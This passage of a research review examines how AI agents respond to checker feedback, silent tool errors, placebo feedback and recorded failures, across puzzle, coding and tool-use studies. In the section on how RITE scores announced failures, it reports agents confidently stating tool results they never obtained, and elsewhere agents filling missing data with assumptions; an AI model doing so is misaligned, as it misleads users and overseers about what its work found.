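The choice of puzzles may have favoured agentic mode. Approximate Labs drew the first 30 puzzles from only four types, chosen partly because they lead to useful rounds of checking and correction. For the three top models, it added 60 puzzles spread evenly over all 20 types, but six of these puzzles were apparently already in the first set. The four original types therefore make up 36 of the 84 distinct puzzles, or 43%, compared with 20% of the full benchmark.

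The mix of puzzle types can also affect which model leads. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) reanalysed the published runs on five types. In direct mode, Claude with extended thinking solved four of nine Nurikabe puzzles and none of 15 Sudokus, while GPT-5.2 at maximum effort solved no Nurikabe puzzles and three Sudokus. The reanalysis also found that, across seven strong models, only 9.6% of the puzzles that a model had failed in direct mode were retried in agentic mode. A model's best result across both modes is therefore weak evidence of how much agentic mode would have helped on the puzzles that were not retried.

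### Runs that ended in technical errors

The success rates count runs that ended in a technical error as failures. For GPT-5.2 at maximum effort in direct mode, the full results list 132 errors in 300 attempts, or 44%, although the accompanying discussion gives the rate as 35%. All of these requests failed after one to four hours, most after two to three, which suggests that the server was cutting off long requests.

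Agentic mode spreads the thinking over many calls, so each call is less likely to reach such a limit. If errors were as common on the 84 shared puzzles as on the full set, GPT-5.2 returned no answer in direct mode to between 29 and 37 of them. Its gain was 30 puzzles, so the whole gain could in principle come from puzzles on which direct mode timed out. That's unlikely to be the full explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had no direct errors and GPT-5.2 at high effort had only three, and both did better in agentic mode, though on different sets of puzzles. Still, the 35.7-point gain can't all be credited to feedback.

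The errors ended 33 of the 84 agentic runs by Claude with extended thinking, compared with 11 of its 300 runs in direct mode. Its small gain in agentic mode may therefore understate how much the tools could help it. If every interrupted run had succeeded, its agentic score would have been 73% instead of 33%.

Leaving out the interrupted runs would be a poor correction, since a model is more likely to run into a limit on a puzzle it can't solve. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved nine of the ten agentic puzzles it finished without an error, which would give it a score of 90%. A second configuration of the same model, apparently with a context window of a million tokens, had no errors on the same 30 puzzles and solved 11, or 37%, so most of the interrupted runs would probably have failed.

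### What comes with the checker

Even without technical errors, agentic mode would differ from direct mode in several ways, most obviously in the amount of computation. The median agentic run took 29 turns and 17 minutes, one in ten took at least 113 turns, and the longest took more than 1,221 turns and 14 hours.

For Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the average recorded cost per attempt rose more than 200-fold, from 5 cents to $10.89. The real increase was larger, because the records omit tokens from runs that ended in errors, and two thirds of its runs did. When Approximate Labs gave the same model extended thinking instead of tools, it solved 27.3% of the full set in direct mode, with no checker, at $3.18 per attempt. Without extended thinking, it had solved almost none in that mode. GPT-5.2 also improved with reasoning in direct mode, from one solved puzzle without it to 81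 at maximum effort.

Approximate Labs treats deeper reasoning and repeated interaction with the checker as two separate ways to improve. GPT-5.2's large gain gives this some support, since the model was already reasoning at maximum effort. Claude's gain without extended thinking is weaker support, because each extra turn also gave it another chance to reason. GPT-5.2's average cost per attempt also rose, from $3.76 to $9.74. A fair test would need to use the same amount of computation in both modes.

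Resets add another advantage. In one published run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a LITS puzzle, in which the player places a four-cell block in every region, after 214 tool calls and 62 resets. Its 63 attempts averaged between three and four calls each, so many of them were probably a batch of moves, a look at the result and a reset. A model with a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 63 independent attempts. Sonnet could learn from its failed attempts, so this wasn't pure resampling, but resampling alone could account for much of such a success.

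A newer result shows that repeated attempts can raise scores on these puzzles even without any feedback messages. Sghaier and colleagues trained a small 7-million-parameter network, which is not a language model, on several of the puzzle types. A single run solved 62.6% of the 49 benchmark puzzles they used. They then ran the network 100 times on each puzzle, with random noise and more steps per run, and used its built-in estimate of correctness to pick the answer. This raised the score to 91.2%, and most of the gain came from the repeated runs.

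On a separate set of puzzles, picking one of the 100 answers at random solved 80.0%, picking by the network's own estimate solved 94.6%, and picking with a perfect checker would have solved 96.0%. The network never received feedback on an attempt, so the gain came from choosing well among its answers. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the language models, which may never have trained on these puzzle types. Sghaier and colleagues consider direct mode fairer for a comparison with language models, because agentic mode supplies a perfect verifier. As the Sudoku example shows, however, that verifier is perfect only in detecting broken rules and finished puzzles.

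The successors to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 would probably score higher in both modes. The gap between the modes may also have changed, since a model that solves most puzzles in one reply has less to gain from a checker.

### Many turns without the checker

Pencil Puzzle Bench has no condition in which the model gets many turns, a stored board and resets but no checker. Its results therefore can't show how many, if any, of GPT-5.2's 30 extra puzzles were solved because of the rule messages. The repeat condition in the 8-puzzle was roughly this kind of control. To create one here, Approximate Labs would have to remove both the checking tool and the automatic reply that the puzzle isn't complete, since that reply would still tell the model when it was wrong.

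*TopoBench* comes closer to separating these factors. Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 the same 50 hard Bridges puzzles with different sets of tools. Some tools reported facts about the current position, such as how many bridges each island still needed and which moves were legal, but none indicated that the model's plan was wrong.

| Tools | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None, whole solution in one reply | 40% |
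| Moves and a structured summary of the position | 46% |
| Moves, a structured summary and a redrawn board | 42% |
| Moves and the full set of structured queries | 50% |

DeepSeek did best when the program worked out more of the consequences of the rules for it. Redrawing the board didn't help. DeepSeek solved two fewer puzzles when redrawing was added to the structured summary, and the same number when it was added to the full set of queries. Each puzzle is worth two percentage points, and even in the best condition DeepSeek solved only five more puzzles than in the one-reply condition, which could be chance. With the structured summary, the share of answers with a valid board rose from 50% to 100%, but the share of solved puzzles rose by only six points, so most of the difficulty remained without illegal positions, as in the 8-puzzle.

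An older test also used many turns, a stored board and no rule messages. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 Sudoku puzzles, most with unusual extra rules. In one mode, the model wrote the whole solution at once. In the other, it placed at least one digit per turn and saw the updated board, but it couldn't take a digit back, and the first wrong digit ended the run.

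Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11% in both modes. DeepSeek R1 did slightly better over many turns, rising from 6% to 9%, while the small Qwen 3 30B dropped from 7% to 1%. These models are old, and the rule on wrong digits was much harsher than anything in Pencil Puzzle Bench, where a model can undo its mistakes. A player who knew that rule could also infer from each new turn that all the digits so far were right, so even this test gave some feedback.

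## Tool failures that are announced and tool failures that are not

In the puzzles, the mistakes were the model's own, and a careful player could have found nearly all of them from the board and the rules. An agent that works with databases, search engines and other software can also go wrong because it receives incorrect data. If a customer database returns the wrong age, the agent can reason perfectly and still give a wrong answer, and rechecking its reasoning won't help. It needs outside evidence, such as a second record that contradicts the first or a different result when it runs the query again.

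Models also treat a claim differently depending on where it appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an experiment on mathematics and logic problems in which researchers moved a false claim, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to a message from another source, such as a user or a tool. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was in the message. This suggests that errors from outside are easier to catch when the model can check them itself, as it can with a sum. The result may not apply to facts the model usually can't work out, such as a customer's age.

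### Noticing a message and noticing a wrong value

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and broke one tool call in most runs. Some faults produced an error message because the tool timed out, had disappeared or no longer accepted a parameter. In other runs, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

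A separate model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether it had treated the result as a problem. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with a wrong value, and 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked. If they raised false alarms at that last rate whatever the tool returned, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

Kraishan added an instruction for two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was as expected. The detection rate for wrong values hardly changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

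The wrong values did surprisingly little damage by the study's measure of recovery. The task's files, bookings and accounts ended up in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time after a wrong value and 59.6% of the time after a timeout. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. But a wrong value that an agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing any file or booking, so a test has to judge the answer to find that damage.

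### One recorded run with three endings

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, did this with nine e-commerce workflows from an internal company platform, for tasks such as recommending products and suggesting topics for live streams. They recorded complete runs and picked 167 points at which an intermediate value mattered to the outcome. At each point, the model receives the recorded history, ending with the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an open failure such as an error message. It then continues freely for up to 25 steps.

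All three versions use the same question, history and tools. The model can repair every error by repeating the original tool call, which then returns the correct value.

The researchers illustrate a silent error with a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based tokens for fans. The profile tool initially labels this user's interest "local sports", but after an update that gives too much weight to one word, it returns "blockchain". That label is valid for some users, so the software reports no failure. An agent relying on it will search for blockchain material, and its recommendations will be wrong even if it makes no further mistake. To catch the error, the agent would have to compare the label with the user's viewing history.

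In one published run, the same kind of error affected the final answer. The task asked GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to choose between finance and pets as a user's main interest and to suggest keywords for live streams. The request mentioned news about the battery maker CATL and content on earning money with AI. The researchers had changed the category of one article in the user's reading history from finance and stocks to pets and cats. GLM-5.2 treated the long reading time for that article as strong evidence of an interest in pets. It then fetched summaries of videos the user had watched. These were about comedy, daily life and public speaking, not pets, but the model took the absence of finance as confirmation. It requested keywords on that basis, got cat food and cat litter, and recommended them.

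The table shows three of the ten models and the range for all ten.

| Model | Success with correct value | Success after announced failure | Success after silent error | Announced failures noticed | Silent errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 59.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.7% | 53.3% | 32.7% | 46.8% | 21.2% |
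| All ten models | 71.6–82.7% | 50.7–56.4% | 27.7–40.3% | 46.8–59.4% | 20.8–33.6% |

Every model did worse after a silent error than after an announced failure, by 21.4 points on average when the researchers compared the same points in the workflows. Announced failures also lowered the success rates of the three models in the table by 19 to 29 points, although repeating one call would have produced the right value.

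An error message helps only if the agent acts on it. Woo and colleagues gave six smaller open models a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, where the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six repeated it in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The researchers then built software that repeats the error in a new message, with instructions for what to do next. On ToolMaze, a test with deliberate tool faults, this raised success after announced errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks.

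The scoring in *RITE* also makes announced failures look worse than they may be in practice. The judge, another language model, counts an incomplete answer as a failure, so an agent that admits it couldn't get the data scores the same as one that gives a wrong answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) treats these outcomes separately. In its tests, 6–26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained, usually because it had accepted faulty data when it first received it. A company would much rather have the honest report, so the practical difference between announced and silent failures may be larger than the gap in success rates.

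The judge was stricter than the human annotators. In a sample of 100 runs, it counted 69 as successful, while the majority of annotators counted 89. The same judge scored all three conditions, so their ranking is more reliable than the absolute success rates.

### Noticing, fetching again and using the new value

To recover from a silent error, an agent has to suspect the value the tool returned, get a better one and then use it. Some agents failed at each step.

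The agents noticed 24% of the silent errors on average. The researchers counted an error as noticed only if the agent identified a problem in its reasoning and then acted on it. This measure is stricter than Kraishan's and helps explain why agents noticed barely half of the announced failures. The main results don't include how often agents flagged correct values, so some of the 24% could be general caution.

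Agents called the original tool again in 147 of about 1,575 silent-error runs, or roughly 9%. The tool returned the correct value 87 times and something that matched neither the correct value nor the false one the other 60 times, perhaps because the agent had changed the request. Among agents that noticed the error, 65.5% of those that called the tool again completed the task, compared with 38.7% of those that didn't.

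A third of the agents that noticed the error and called again still failed. In one published example, Qwen3.6-35B had to extract viewers' comments from the opening stage of a live stream and judge the sentiment of the final one. The researchers had shifted the start and end times in an earlier request by 140 seconds. The model didn't detect this, but its next call failed with an error because the request lacked the stream's identifier. When it rebuilt the request to add the identifier, it copied the correct times from the task, so the announced error led it to fix the silent one by accident. It then retrieved the comments up to the last second. But the tool that should have marked the stream's stages returned nothing, so the model assumed that the opening lasted ten minutes. It chose a comment from about one minute into an hour-long recording.

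The researchers also tested State Checker, an aid that makes the model consider, before using a tool result, whether the result is trustworthy and whether to verify it. They tried it with three models on about half of the silent errors. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool more often, and GLM-5.2 made more than three times as many repeat calls. Success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

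Noticing an error adds little on its own, based on a rough calculation from the published rates. Agents completed 33% of the silent-error runs on average. If noticed errors led to success at the rates above, agents that noticed nothing must have completed about 28%. (An agent can succeed with a false value if the error doesn't affect the outcome. For example, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both pass a threshold of 60.) If an aid raised noticing by 20 points without leading to more repeat calls, success in the runs with newly noticed errors would rise from 28% to 38.7%, adding about 2 points overall. If every newly noticed error also led to a repeat call, the gain would be 7 or 8 points. That estimate is probably too high, since the agents that checked without prompting may have had easier cases.

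Some false values were harder to recover from than others. When the researchers replaced a category with one that was too broad or too narrow, models kept only 18% of the success they had with correct values. When they substituted a similar product or person, models kept 61%. A wrong category looks normal unless the agent compares it with the rest of the user's history, as the blockchain example shows. Wrong numbers were the easiest to notice, but models still kept only 30% of their success. Errors early in a workflow also led to less success than later ones, although agents noticed them more often, probably because more steps depended on them.

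### A false value is more than a missing warning

It's tempting to read the 21-point gap as the benefit of an error message. But the two conditions differ in more than the message. After an announced failure the agent has no value and must find one before it can continue. After a silent error it has a value that appears to settle the matter. The gap therefore combines the effect of a missing warning with the effect of misleading evidence. Four combinations are possible:

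| | Failure message | No failure message |
|---|---|---|
| No value | *RITE*'s announced failure | An unchanged screen, or a hidden error message |
| False value | A false value with a warning | *RITE*'s silent error |

*RITE* compares conditions in opposite corners of this table. To isolate the effect of the warning, a test would have to compare two conditions in the same row.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of false evidence. Its agent has eight steps to search, read and answer a HotpotQA question, which usually requires facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The prompt and tools stay the same, and only the text that the search returns changes. The scores are for Qwen2.5-7B, now an old model, on 300 questions. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, here from 0 to 100.

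| What the search returned | F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct pages throughout | 44.8 |
| One wrong page, then correct pages | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Plausible wrong pages throughout | 9.5 |
| Off-target paragraphs throughout | 4.7 |

Withholding the evidence lowered the score by 22.5 points. Replacing it with plausible wrong pages lowered the score by another 12.8 points, and replacing it with off-target paragraphs lowered it by another 17.6. False evidence can therefore do substantially more harm than missing evidence.

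How much harm off-target paragraphs do depends on what the model already knows. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct pages and 52.7 with no evidence, since it could answer many of the questions from memory, but only 2.8 with off-target paragraphs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.1, 2.9 and 0.1 in the same three conditions. Its score had little room to fall below the no-evidence level because it could hardly answer any of the questions without the search.

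These very low scores probably don't come only from agents believing false evidence. In FEVER, another of the tests, the agent decides whether evidence supports a claim. There are at most three possible verdicts, so random guessing would get at least a third right on average. With off-target paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B got 11.0% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 3.1%. Scores this far below chance mean that the agents either chose the wrong verdict very consistently or often failed to give a valid one. The second seems likely, because GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when HotpotQA searches returned off-target paragraphs. If agents keep searching because the tool seems to work, part of the harm comes from wasted steps, whereas an agent that gets no evidence has a better reason to stop and answer from memory.

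One false page followed by correct ones did far less damage, and the agent scored 16.8 points higher than with no evidence. This condition is in one respect the closest match to *RITE*, which also supplies a single false value and then allows access to the truth. Yet models in *RITE* did worse with the false value than with none. The results probably differ because a HotpotQA question normally takes several searches, so the agent sees correct pages whether or not it suspects the first one. In *RITE*, the history shows the lookup as finished, so an agent that suspects nothing has no reason to repeat it. The harm from one false value seems to depend heavily on whether the task would lead the agent to check the evidence again anyway.

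Neither study tests a false value with a specific warning attached. In the closest test, Zhang, Wan and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results and told the agent in its prompt that tool results might be unreliable. The warning raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points. But a general warning doesn't identify which result is false, so this gain is weak evidence of how much a specific warning would help.

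They also tried a filter that ran each search twice and passed on a result only if the two versions largely agreed. Otherwise the agent got a message that there were no results, which in effect replaced false evidence with an announced failure. The filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.5 to 5.9 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.7 to 4.8. The researchers argue that rejecting bad evidence helps only a model that can answer without it, and Llama mostly couldn't.

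The filter's error rate is another possible explanation. When 30% of results are false, both versions of a search are correct only 49% of the time. In Qwen's runs, the filter let through 527 of 1,043 results, or 51%, and withheld the rest. Without the filter, 70% of the results would have been correct. The filter never let a false result through, but for a model that depends on the search, the loss of evidence can easily outweigh that benefit.

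### When an action changes nothing

The remaining combination is no value and no message. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it in *MIRAGE-Bench* with agents that use websites and office software. They took recorded runs and replaced the screen after an important action with a copy of the screen from before it. The agent then had to choose its next step. The screen accurately showed that nothing had happened, but the agent got no message about it.

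In one simulated office, an agent had to tell several colleagues that their passwords were invalid. It clicked to move from one colleague's chat to another's, but the first chat stayed open. An agent that assumed the click had worked would send the second colleague's password to the first.

A judge model gave full credit to an agent that recognised the action had failed and responded sensibly. It gave partial credit to an agent that responded sensibly without mentioning the failure, for example by trying the same click as if for the first time. The share of responses with no credit ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with GPT-4o at 38.5%. The models are all old, and the researchers chose moments when agents were likely to go wrong, so these rates don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

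Some agents noticed that they couldn't reach a colleague but still filled in the missing salaries with assumptions, which the researchers also classed as hallucination. The test stops after one step, so an agent that would have found its mistake on the next screen gets no credit.

An agent can do much better if it can easily find out what happened. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study on shortening agents' records of their work, includes a small test with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent had run a command that failed with a ValueError, a standard Python error. The researchers continued from that point with the error message either visible or hidden. When the agent could see the message, it went straight to editing in all nine trials. When it couldn't, it ran another command in all nine trials and got the same error again.

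In that test, the agent needed one extra call to get the information when the message was hidden, though nine trials with one model can't establish a general rate. A repeated call would have exposed the error both there and in *RITE*. DeepSeek V4 Flash had no result to rely on and ran another command every time, while the agents in *RITE* had a plausible value and called the tool again in only 9% of runs. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that agents are less likely to investigate when a tool returns a false result than when it returns nothing.

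Rerunning a command also has to be safe. In this test, the command could run twice without harm, and the error came back because the fault was still there. If the hidden result had been a payment confirmation, an agent that repeated the call to find out what had happened might have paid twice.

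## Separating what the message says from the effect of trying again

A feedback message usually comes with another attempt, a longer prompt and a record of earlier answers, any of which could change the score. Leaving the message out, as the repeat condition did in the 8-puzzle, shows the message's overall effect. But removing the message also shortens the prompt and changes its layout, and language models can react to a prompt's layout as well as its meaning.

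Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving one group a pill with no active ingredient. *Placebo feedback* serves the same purpose here. It matches real feedback in form and amount but has no link to the model's actual errors. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, describes two ways to make it. One is to remove the content about the error and keep the rest of the prompt. The other is to keep the content but attach it to the wrong errors.

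### Scrambled feedback on program tests

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) scrambled the feedback that models received while writing tests for programs. The models read a programming problem with up to three examples and wrote inputs to expose bugs. A good input was one that correct programs handled and faulty programs got wrong. The faulty programs were real submissions to programming problems.

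The researchers split the faulty programs for each problem in half. Over three rounds, the model got feedback on one half, and its score was the share of the other half that its best tests caught. The halves then swapped roles. The real feedback listed the model's earlier inputs, the labels of the faulty programs each input had caught, and the labels of those still uncaught. It included no code or program output.

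The placebo kept the prompt, the number of rounds, the length of the history, the number of programs caught and the highest counts for single inputs. It shuffled which input had caught which program. Suppose the problem is to print the largest number in a list, and the feedback covers nine faulty programs, F1 to F9:

| Earlier input | Real feedback: caught | Placebo feedback: caught |
|---|---|---|
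| Only negative numbers | F2, F5 | F8 |
| A single number | F7 | none |
| An ordinary mixed list | none | F1, F4 |

Both versions report three programs caught, two by one input and one by another, and six still to catch. The real version suggests that some programs mishandle negative numbers, perhaps because they start their running maximum at zero, so the model could try more inputs containing negative numbers. The placebo could lead the model to try more inputs like the ordinary list, which actually caught nothing.

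Liang and colleagues ran this comparison with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, on two sets of problems. The table also shows the score for resampling, in which the model wrote its tests in independent calls. The brackets give 95% intervals, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

| Problems | Model | Resampling | Placebo | Real feedback | Real minus placebo, in points |
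|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 external | Qwen2.5 | 23.6% | 17.4% | 17.5% | +0.13 (−1.56 to +1.80) |
| 114 external | Qwen3.5 | 21.2% | 24.4% | 23.9% | −0.50 (−2.13 to +1.08) |
| 138 held-out | Qwen2.5 | 42.4% | 31.0% | 33.0% | +1.99 (+0.08 to +3.88) |
| 138 held-out | Qwen3.5 | 49.9% | 54.4% | 54.7% | +0.28 (−1.41 to +2.03) |

Qwen2.5 did worse with feedback and Qwen3.5 did better, but scrambled feedback, shown in the placebo column, had nearly the same effect on each model. Most of the change must therefore come from something that real and scrambled feedback share, such as the longer prompt, the list of earlier inputs or the running count of programs caught.

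The likely cause for Qwen2.5 is formatting. On the external problems, the program could read only about a quarter of the model's output in the later rounds, whichever feedback it got. Qwen3.5 handled the longer prompt much better. On the held-out problems, it produced about 1.85 valid tests per call in either loop, compared with 1.5 when resampling.

### Why the effect is unresolved

Before seeing any model's output on the held-out problems, Liang and colleagues set two points as the smallest difference that would matter. They would call real and placebo feedback equivalent if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay between −2 and +2, and real feedback better if it lay entirely above +2. Neither model's interval met either condition. The interval for Qwen3.5 extended 0.03 points outside the equivalence range, and the one for Qwen2.5 ran from almost no benefit to nearly four points.

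The positive result for Qwen2.5 was also fragile. The model produced slightly more usable tests with real feedback, 0.84 per round compared with 0.79. When the researchers reanalysed the data with equal numbers of usable tests, the difference fell from +1.99 to −0.30. For Qwen3.5, it rose from +0.28 to +0.78. This reanalysis may overcorrect, because accurate feedback could help partly by leading the model to write more usable tests.

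The experiment's history is another reason for caution. The researchers designed the placebo for the external problems only after seeing the results with real feedback. For the held-out problems, they had planned to require 20 faulty programs per problem, but too few problems qualified, so they lowered the minimum to 18 before running any model. They disclose both decisions and call the benefit of detailed feedback unresolved, not absent.

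That seems the right reading, partly because the real feedback gave so little information. A label such as F5 doesn't describe the bug in the program, so the model had to guess from its own inputs what kind of mistake it had caught. The placebo also kept the true count of programs caught, which showed overall progress. The experiment therefore tests only whether it helps to know which input caught which program, and a message that explains the bug could help much more.

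### A checker that rewards invalid tests

Liang and colleagues report a separate problem with the checker. A common shortcut is to run each new input on one accepted program and treat its output as the right answer. This can go wrong when the input breaks the rules of the problem. If the problem promises a list with at least one number and the model submits an empty list, the accepted program may print 0 while other programs crash or print something else. The checker then counts this as the model catching faulty programs, although the test is meaningless.

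To measure the effect of a faulty checker, the researchers compared the model's original tests, at most three per problem, with a larger set that added six mechanical variations. With one accepted program as the checker, the larger set seemed to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more of the faulty programs. The researchers then ran the chosen tests on the remaining accepted programs and removed any test on which the programs disagreed. The gain fell to between −1.5 and +2.2 points, so the faulty checker had inflated it by 9.46 to 14.85 points, depending on the model and the set of problems.

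Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the removed inputs without knowing where they came from. The study's weighted estimate is that both would judge 94.4% of such inputs invalid and 3.6% valid, so the audit was mostly right but removed a few valid tests. Adding just one more accepted program cut the apparent gains to about four points, so a smaller audit would have caught most of the problem.

After the audit, resampling beat the mechanical variations by 6.01 to 18.83 points. Both methods had nine candidate tests per problem, but resampling used three model calls and the variations used one, so their computation budgets were unequal. On the external problems, mechanical variations of the published examples outperformed both methods, catching 27.6% of the faulty programs without any model calls.

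The mechanical variations made no use of feedback, so this inflation isn't evidence about feedback messages. But the same checker also exaggerated the feedback loop's lead over resampling. For Qwen3.5 on the external problems, that lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.7 after the audit. The difference between the feedback and placebo loops changed less, by about a point at most, because the lenient checker raised both loops' scores.

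### Messages that name the fault

A more specific message can make a larger difference. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tests models that translate ordinary sentences into signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about timing, such as "the pressure must drop within five seconds". One version of the feedback identified the error, such as a wrong time interval or a missing condition. The other said only that the translation was incorrect and told the model to try again. All four models scored higher with the specific message, by 9.6 to 26.5 points.

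Both versions gave the model a verdict and another attempt, so neither the verdict nor the extra attempt explains the gap. The generic message was not a full placebo, since it differed from the specific one in form. A message that identifies which interval is wrong also gives the model part of the solution, as the hints in multiple-choice and programming tests did.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, did use a placebo with the same form. Three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters worked on 290 combinations of model and problem in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. Each combination got four new attempts under each condition. The real feedback gave facts from the failed tests, and the placebo gave the same number of generic bullet points in the same template. The totals here follow from the differences that İşcan reports:

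| What the prompt added to the problem | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| The failed program and facts from the tests | 26 |

The facts clearly mattered in this comparison, because they led to 15 more solutions than the placebo. But the failed program had done so much harm that the facts only brought the score back to 26, the same as a fresh start. This tie doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. The size of the facts' benefit is also uncertain, because the placebo did better than the facts in a small separate sample.

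### Corrective gain

The table suggests that showing a model its own failure can be harmful. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this directly in tool use. A program that runs an agent normally adds each failed call and its error message to the transcript, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the call. Gumaan compared the probability that the model writes a particular wrong call before and after this record appears:

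corrective gain = ln P(failed call, before) − ln P(failed call, after)

The gain is positive if the record made the failed call less likely, as intended, and negative if it made the call more likely. It is measured in *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72, so a gain of −2 nats means the call became about 7.4 times as likely.

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and messages. Each wrong call was a correct one with a deliberate fault, such as *contact_name* in place of *name*. The average gain was −17.38 nats, or a factor of about 35 million. A factor this large is plausible because the probability of writing any exact string is tiny to begin with. The same factor would take a call from one chance in a billion to about 3.5%. Per token, the unit of text that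 a model writes at each step, the gain was about −1.03 nats, or a factor of 2.8.

To find the cause, Gumaan added a version in which the transcript contains the call followed only by a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded." This splits the change into two parts:

- The effect of having written the call is the change from the original transcript to the one with the neutral acknowledgement. It made repetition more likely by about 14.5 nats.
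- The effect of being told that it failed is the change from the neutral acknowledgement to the error message. It should have made repetition less likely, but it added about 2.8 nats in the wrong direction, perhaps because the message names the tool and the argument again.

In a second setting, where three of the models repaired Python programs, the error message did discourage repetition slightly, but the effect of having written the program was typically about 61 times as large.

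The models' most likely output changed less uniformly than the probabilities. Before the attempt, the failed call was not any model's most likely reply. Afterwards, the models repeated it word for word in 19% of cases on average, but the rate was 43%, 41% and 27% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, and zero for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen3 0.6B had one of the most negative gains, so a large shift in probability doesn't have to change what a model writes.

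Gumaan also varied the wording of the error message. A bare category name and a long explanation that named the correct argument both left the chance of repetition almost unchanged. Quoting the failed call in the message raised it by 0.71 nats, and a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.33. When the transcript recorded the failure of a different wrong call, the scored call was 13.71 nats less likely than under the normal record. This comparison, a kind of placebo test, shows that most of the effect depends on the particular call in the transcript.

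These results concern repeating one wrong call, not finding the right one. The correct call also became more likely after the failure, by 4.30 nats, because it shares most of its text with the wrong one. The wrong call gained much more, so the correct call became less likely relative to it.

### Illegal moves, losing moves and a model's own mistakes

A follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), applied the same measure to eight small models in Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The average gain was −1.38 nats per token, so a recorded failure made each token of the move about four times as likely. Of this, 1.34 came from having written the move and only 0.04 from being told that it had failed.

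The gains varied widely around the average. Four models had clearly negative gains, and three more had negative gains too close to zero to be sure they were below it. Llama 3.2 1B had a gain of +0.66, so the record worked as intended for that model. Qwen3 0.6B had a gain of −5.45, and the average for the other seven models was only about −0.70.

The gain also depended on the type of failure. It was −1.61 nats per token for illegal moves and −0.39 for legal moves that lost the game or made the puzzle unsolvable, though the interval for the second figure included zero. Losing moves may still be unsafe to record in some games. Their gain was clearly negative in Connect Four, at −0.84, but slightly positive in Sokoban, and the combined figure of −0.39 comes from 23 positions.

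The most important exception concerns mistakes that the models were likely to make themselves. Most of the moves in the main test were artificial errors that a model would rarely have chosen. When Gumaan instead took a failing move from each model's own top three choices, the gain changed sign, to +1.34 nats per token. The record seems to pull the probability of a move towards a middling level, whatever it was before:

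| Probability of the failed move before the attempt | Most likely reply repeats it: before | After the failure record |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% |

An agent in ordinary use fails on moves it chose, which are usually in the bottom row. The record helps there, though the 38% repeat rate is still high. The −17.38 nats in the tool-use study also came from artificial errors, so that figure probably overstates how much an error record harms a working agent. Gumaan raises this possibility but didn't test a model's own likely mistakes in tool use.

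### Which remedies worked

Both studies also let small models act freely under different rules for how the program handled failures. In tool use, Qwen2.5 0.5B attempted 24 tasks. In the games, Qwen2.5 0.5B and SmolLM2 360M played eight episodes of each game under each rule. The repeat rate is the share of failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier one.

| What the program does after a failure | Repeats in tool use | Tool tasks solved | Repeats in games |
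|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the action and the error message | 31% | 42% | 72% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed actions | 24% | 58% | 71% |
| Replaces the action with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% | 75% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% | 94% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the exact failed text | 8% | 42% | 3% |
| Uses the description and blocks the exact text | 7% | 33% | 0% |

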